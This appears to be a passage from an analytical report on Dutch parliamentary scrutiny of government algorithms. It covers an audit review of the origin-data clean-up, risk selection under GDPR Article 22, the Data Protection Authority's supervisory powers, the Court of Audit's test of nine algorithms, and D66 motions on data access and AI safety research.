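The November 2024 review therefore examines procedures. It covers ten ministries, but not the finance and social affairs ministries, which already had their own investigations under way when the clean-up began. Auditdienst Rijk concluded that all ten had taken steps to make their search accurate and complete, though some had done far more than others. At some ministries, one official did the work alongside their regular job. Few ministries started from their own data-processing register, often because they knew it was out of date.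 The auditors could not always reconstruct how a ministry had tested for improper use.

They also found that the justice ministry had overlooked its own inspectorate and the Police Academy, which the ministry corrected during the review. So Dekker-Abdulaziz had been partly right about the police.

Three ministries (interior, defence and justice) had found something to clean up, mostly uses of origin data that were lawful but unnecessary. The auditors thought it striking that these three had interpreted their task broadly or taken more precautions than the rest. These ministries probably had more origin data to find, because they are responsible for passports, border checks and the police, but the others may also have found nothing because they did not look as hard.

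State Secretary Szabó, Van Huffelen's successor, replied on 2 December 2024 in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. He accepted four of the five recommendations, including one to agree on definitions before starting any similar operation. The fifth was to let a central office report on behalf of all ministries, and he rejected it because each minister is responsible for their own data. He maintained that the ministries' tests were as reproducible as possible, which is hard to reconcile with what the auditors wrote. He did not mention the bias studies in the letter.

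### Risk selection and Article 22

Meanwhile the Data Protection Authority had arrived at a similar demand by another route. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made solely by a computer if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It is debatable whether selecting someone for a check is such a decision. In a motion printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, the record of a debate on 20 February 2025, Six Dijkstra summarised the regulator's view. Public bodies may use algorithms to select people only if:

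- they periodically investigate and address the risk of discrimination;
- a human plays a meaningful part;
- being selected does not automatically have other serious consequences;
- the people concerned can know about the selection.

The first condition is close to what Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for, but broader. She wanted studies of a few algorithms a year, while the regulator required regular investigation of all such selection. The long waits of new applicants at Toeslagen had shown that the third condition matters too.

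The cabinet concluded from the discussion that risk selection needed no specific legislation if any consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention. It therefore withheld the list of possibly illegal algorithms that it had intended to give the House. Ergin (2025), a member of DENK, asked in *Motie van het lid Ergin* for a list of all algorithms whose consequences followed without such intervention. Szabó advised against the motion because the algorithm register would provide the information. Ergin objected that only 4 per cent of algorithms were in the register.

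He also complained that the cabinet was late with a promised analysis of the SCHUFA judgment. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a high risk score might count as a decision even when an official formally takes the next step.

On 4 March the House rejected Ergin's motion, although D66 voted for it, according to the Tweede Kamer. It also rejected his motion to investigate whether private companies used the government's guideline on non-discrimination, which D66 had supported too. The House unanimously adopted a motion by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra under which public bodies would always have to tell people when an automated or partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, and explain how to object or complain.

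This would help people challenge individual decisions, but it would not do what Dekker-Abdulaziz wanted. Someone who receives such a letter cannot see whether the algorithm selects people from one district four times as often as people from another. The motion also does not cover people whom an algorithm selects for a check that leads to no decision, such as most of the honest residents in the example above.

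### The discrimination test

In 2026 the House discussed a more general tool, the discrimination test (discriminatietoets). The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, had recommended it for the whole public sector. The test has one version for policy processes and another for public services. The cabinet decided to keep it voluntary and to appoint a team to promote it.

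Mpanzu Bamenga of D66 accepted this for the time being. In a motion from a debate on 10 June 2026, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, he and members of four other parties asked the government to aim to have as many public bodies as possible, ideally all, use the test. Organisations with their own equally good instrument would be exempt. Interior minister Heerma left the motion to the judgement of the House, but advised against one by Van Baarle to make the test compulsory and periodic. Van Baarle's version is closer to Dekker-Abdulaziz's wish for regular checks, but a test of policies and services would not necessarily include the deep statistical analysis that she considered the only way to establish bias.

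Sandra Beckerman of the SP wanted to go much further. She claimed that more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms had turned out to be discriminatory and unlawful, and asked the government to follow the State Commission's advice on profiling. As she described the advice, the government should stop its current data-driven profiling until it can guarantee that the systems are fair. Under that rule, the foreign ministry would have needed its validation study before using the visa algorithm at all. Heerma called her motion premature because the cabinet had yet to respond to the advice. The House was due to vote on the motions on 16 June.

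## What did she ask about supervision and access to personal data?

The clean-up operation left each ministry to judge its own algorithms. In January 2023 an outside supervisor, promised in the coalition agreement, started work as a new directorate of the Data Protection Authority. Dekker-Abdulaziz welcomed it, but in the debate of 15 February 2023 she asked what it could do. Van Huffelen answered that it could investigate and impose fines wherever an algorithm processes personal data, but that broader supervision had no legal basis yet.

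### Supervisor or centre of expertise?

According to the Tweede Kamer, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the authority would mainly consult with others or supervise directly, and whether it would act only after something had gone wrong or also beforehand. She asked whether it could impose fines in its new role and overrule sector regulators. She also asked when the House would hear whether new legislation was needed. She assumed that the supervisor would deal only with central government, not with companies or municipalities.

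Others had already formed a view of the supervisor. Slootweg of the CDA, a coalition party, noted that Van Huffelen had lowered expectations by writing that the supervisor could not solve every problem with the money available. He thought it might be more of a centre of expertise, a term Leijten of the SP found very apt. Van Baarle of DENK called it a supervisor that does not supervise, and wanted one that walks into organisations and tells them to open their drawers and computers.

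Slootweg wanted to let the authority start and give it more "teeth" along the way. Leijten feared that this choice would soon be impossible to reverse, and doubted that an underfunded regulator could take on another task. She suggested that the Court of Audit might be a more logical supervisor because it really looks inside algorithms, though she said it managed only six a year. The court can report what it finds but cannot fine anyone.

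Van Huffelen objected to the idea that the authority was powerless. She said it had two roles. The first was enforcing privacy law, and she mentioned its fine against the tax authority. That fine came before the new directorate, so it shows only that the power already existed. The second was working with other regulators on common standards for algorithms, and this role had no legal basis.

Dekker-Abdulaziz's questions therefore got rather different answers:

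- **Fines:** the authority could impose them, but only under privacy law.
- **Other regulators:** it could insist on its own reading of the rules on personal data. On anything else it had to cooperate. Kathmann of the PvdA asked what would happen if the others refused, and Van Huffelen promised to talk to them in March and inform the House.
- **Acting beforehand:** nobody needed the authority's permission to start using an algorithm. Van Huffelen told Slootweg that it would probably not get that role, because it would then have to hand out a kind of quality mark.
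- **New legislation:** Dekker-Abdulaziz recalled a plan for legislation by the middle of 2023. Van Huffelen referred to the register, the new supervisor and the implementation framework, none of which was a law.

Her assumption about central government was too narrow, though nobody corrected it. The powers Van Huffelen described come from the GDPR, which also applies to companies and municipalities. Van Huffelen also had both the public and the private sector in mind for the wider supervision. Dekker-Abdulaziz worried about one private use, the algorithms that recommend posts on social media, because experts had told her that the AI Act would not count them as high-risk. Van Huffelen replied that another European law, the Digital Services Act, covered them.

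Leijten objected that the authority could not check whether an algorithm was safe or whether too many people had access to it, and could not take one offline. This is mostly wrong for algorithms that process personal data, because the GDPR requires organisations to secure such data and its Article 58 lets a regulator ban the processing. Her objection holds for algorithms that use no personal data, such as one that decides which bridges an inspectorate checks first. Van Huffelen replied that most high-risk algorithms do use personal data.

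On 28 March Leijten proposed a motion to equip the authority to supervise how government algorithms work, what they contain and how public bodies use them. Van Huffelen advised against it because, according to the Tweede Kamer, she thought the government was already doing this. The House rejected the motion on 4 April, and D66 voted against it (Tweede Kamer). Based on the parties' seats at the time, the motion would still have been two votes short of a majority with D66's support.

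In late 2026 the authority's power to intervene still appears to rest mainly on privacy law. It can demand information, order an organisation to change or stop its processing of personal data, and impose fines. It also coordinates the supervision of algorithms, but this does not put it in charge of other regulators. Van Huffelen had expected the AI Act to give the authority more powers, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It is unclear how far Dutch law lets the authority enforce the parts of the Act that do apply.

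### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

Dekker-Abdulaziz relied mostly on the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) for evidence. For this study, the Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by ministries and other public bodies, using a test it had developed a year earlier from existing laws and standards. The auditors examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethics throughout. For each algorithm, they judged how much risk remained on twelve main points, such as outsourcing, bias and access. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any one of them.

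| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency (CBR) | Helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches number plates to names and addresses for traffic fines | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau | Sends municipalities signals for checks on social assistance | Passed |
| Enterprise agency (RVO) | Estimates risk in applications for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
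| Toeslagen | Helps assess applications for rent benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social insurance bank (SVB) | Helps assess applications for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when the risk of crime is high | Failed on several points |
| Migration department (DG Migratie) | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points |
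| Identity data agency (RvIG) | Helps assess the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points |

Six of the nine audited algorithms failed, but the auditors warned against drawing conclusions about the whole of government. They had deliberately picked algorithms that strongly affect people and that they suspected of being misused.

RvIG had outsourced the development and management of its passport photo algorithm without clear agreements, and did not know which characteristics the algorithm used. It therefore could not tell whether the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

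Access control was a weakness in all six. The organisations could not show that only staff who needed the data and the algorithm had access to them, or that only the right people could change the algorithm. The auditors did not report any abuse of this, but someone with too much access could alter or delete data, or change how an algorithm assesses pension applications.

In most cases nobody had checked for bias either. The auditors recommended checking for it continuously, during design and use. The cabinet already had this advice a year before Dekker-Abdulaziz made her more modest request for bias studies.

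Van Huffelen asked the ministries to have their information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations repaired them. The officers thought they could, and she accepted their judgement. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) presents her request as a sign that she took the findings seriously. But she left the decision to officials in the organisations' own chain of command. Some of the organisations disputed the findings, and the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration department worrying.

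A later investigation suggests that the problem went well beyond these six. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations reported using or having used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Many of these were only experiments, but the auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk.

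### "A greedy data collector"

In the February debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz called the government a greedy data collector. She accepted that it often needs data to provide good services, but said it sometimes collects more than its tasks require. As an example, she cited a Court of Audit finding that the police collected nationality data for their crime prediction system without using them in the calculations. She also mentioned that the interior minister had received a Big Brother Award, a prize for privacy offenders, that week.

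She asked what Van Huffelen was doing about it and what she thought of a proposal from the association of municipalities (VNG). The VNG wanted to add transparency to the general principles of good administration, the standards against which Dutch courts review government decisions. Van Huffelen did not respond to the proposal, and she addressed the question about data collection only after Dekker-Abdulaziz repeated it at the end of the debate.

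Van Huffelen then objected to the word *verzameldrift*, an urge to collect, because it sounded as if the government gathered data for fun. She said the government badly needed its data but had to handle them carefully, and was recruiting data officers for this. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that she was not shaming the government for fun either, since the finding about the police came from the Court of Audit. She asked whether Van Huffelen and her colleagues would try not to collect too much. Van Huffelen said she would, but could not guarantee that nobody in government collected more than necessary.

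There was little evidence of a general urge to collect data. The police were the only one of the nine organisations that the auditors found collecting too much, and most of the others had taken measures against it. The finding about the police did support the narrower claim in Dekker-Abdulaziz's reply, that such an urge existed somewhere in government. But Van Huffelen's answer contained no target, no deadline and nothing specific about the police.

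### A check on who can see the data

At the end of the debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for a two-minute debate, a short plenary session in which members can propose motions, partly because she still wanted to tackle this "data hunger". The motion she proposed there on 28 March would limit who can see personal data, but not how much the government collects.

In this motion, number 985, Dekker-Abdulaziz cited the Court of Audit's finding that six of the nine algorithms had inadequate access controls. She asked the government to introduce a compulsory check before it collects and processes personal data, so that only the people who need the data can access it. She also distinguished between annotated data, which people have labelled, for instance to train an algorithm, and data obtained through the regular access process. She wrote that this difference mattered for access control but did not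 explain how.

Leijten asked whether D66 wanted the stricter rules to apply to the population register (Basisregistratie Personen) too. Public bodies take addresses and other personal details from this register, so extending the rules to it could affect a large part of the government. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied only that, as far as D66 was concerned, the rules should apply to it.

Van Huffelen offered to take the motion over because it supported existing policy. She said both the GDPR and the government's information security standard (BIO) already required strict access control. Dekker-Abdulaziz nodded, the chair recorded the motion as taken over, and the House never voted on it.

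By treating the motion as existing policy, Van Huffelen avoided its only new element, the compulsory check beforehand. Her response committed the cabinet to very little, although it looked like a quick success for a member of a coalition party. Organisations were not following the rules that already existed. The Court of Audit had based its requirements for IT management partly on the same BIO, and six organisations had still failed them.

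Such a check might not have helped much. The GDPR already requires a privacy assessment before high-risk processing, and seven of the nine algorithms, or the processes they belonged to, had undergone one. Four of those seven still failed on access. A check devoted to access might have caught more, but someone would also have to verify afterwards that the organisation had done what it promised, and the motion did not provide for that.

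### Research on AI safety

Her second motion that day, number 986, was about AI in general. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) argued that AI applications were developing ever faster and offered both opportunities and challenges. She cited a warning from the WRR, the scientific council that advises the government, that AI must be brought into line with society's norms and values. She called this principle AI alignment and concluded that it required new research, which she also called AI safety research. She asked the government to look at how it could encourage this research, for example through the research council NWO.

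Researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system can pursue those goals and still discriminate if its developers do not care about discrimination or fail to notice it. The motion referred to human norms and values in general, so it could cover research on either problem.

Van Huffelen left the motion to the judgement of the House, which adopted it unanimously on 4 April 2023. Unanimity was easy to get because the motion did not specify an amount of money, a deadline or a duty to report back. It is unclear what the cabinet did with the motion or whether NWO funded any research as a result.

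The motion was one of several on AI that the House dealt with that day. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), Dekker-Abdulaziz had also proposed a motion for a comprehensive vision on new AI products. She co-signed a motion by Rajkowski of the VVD about talking to organisations about how to reduce AI's risks to society.
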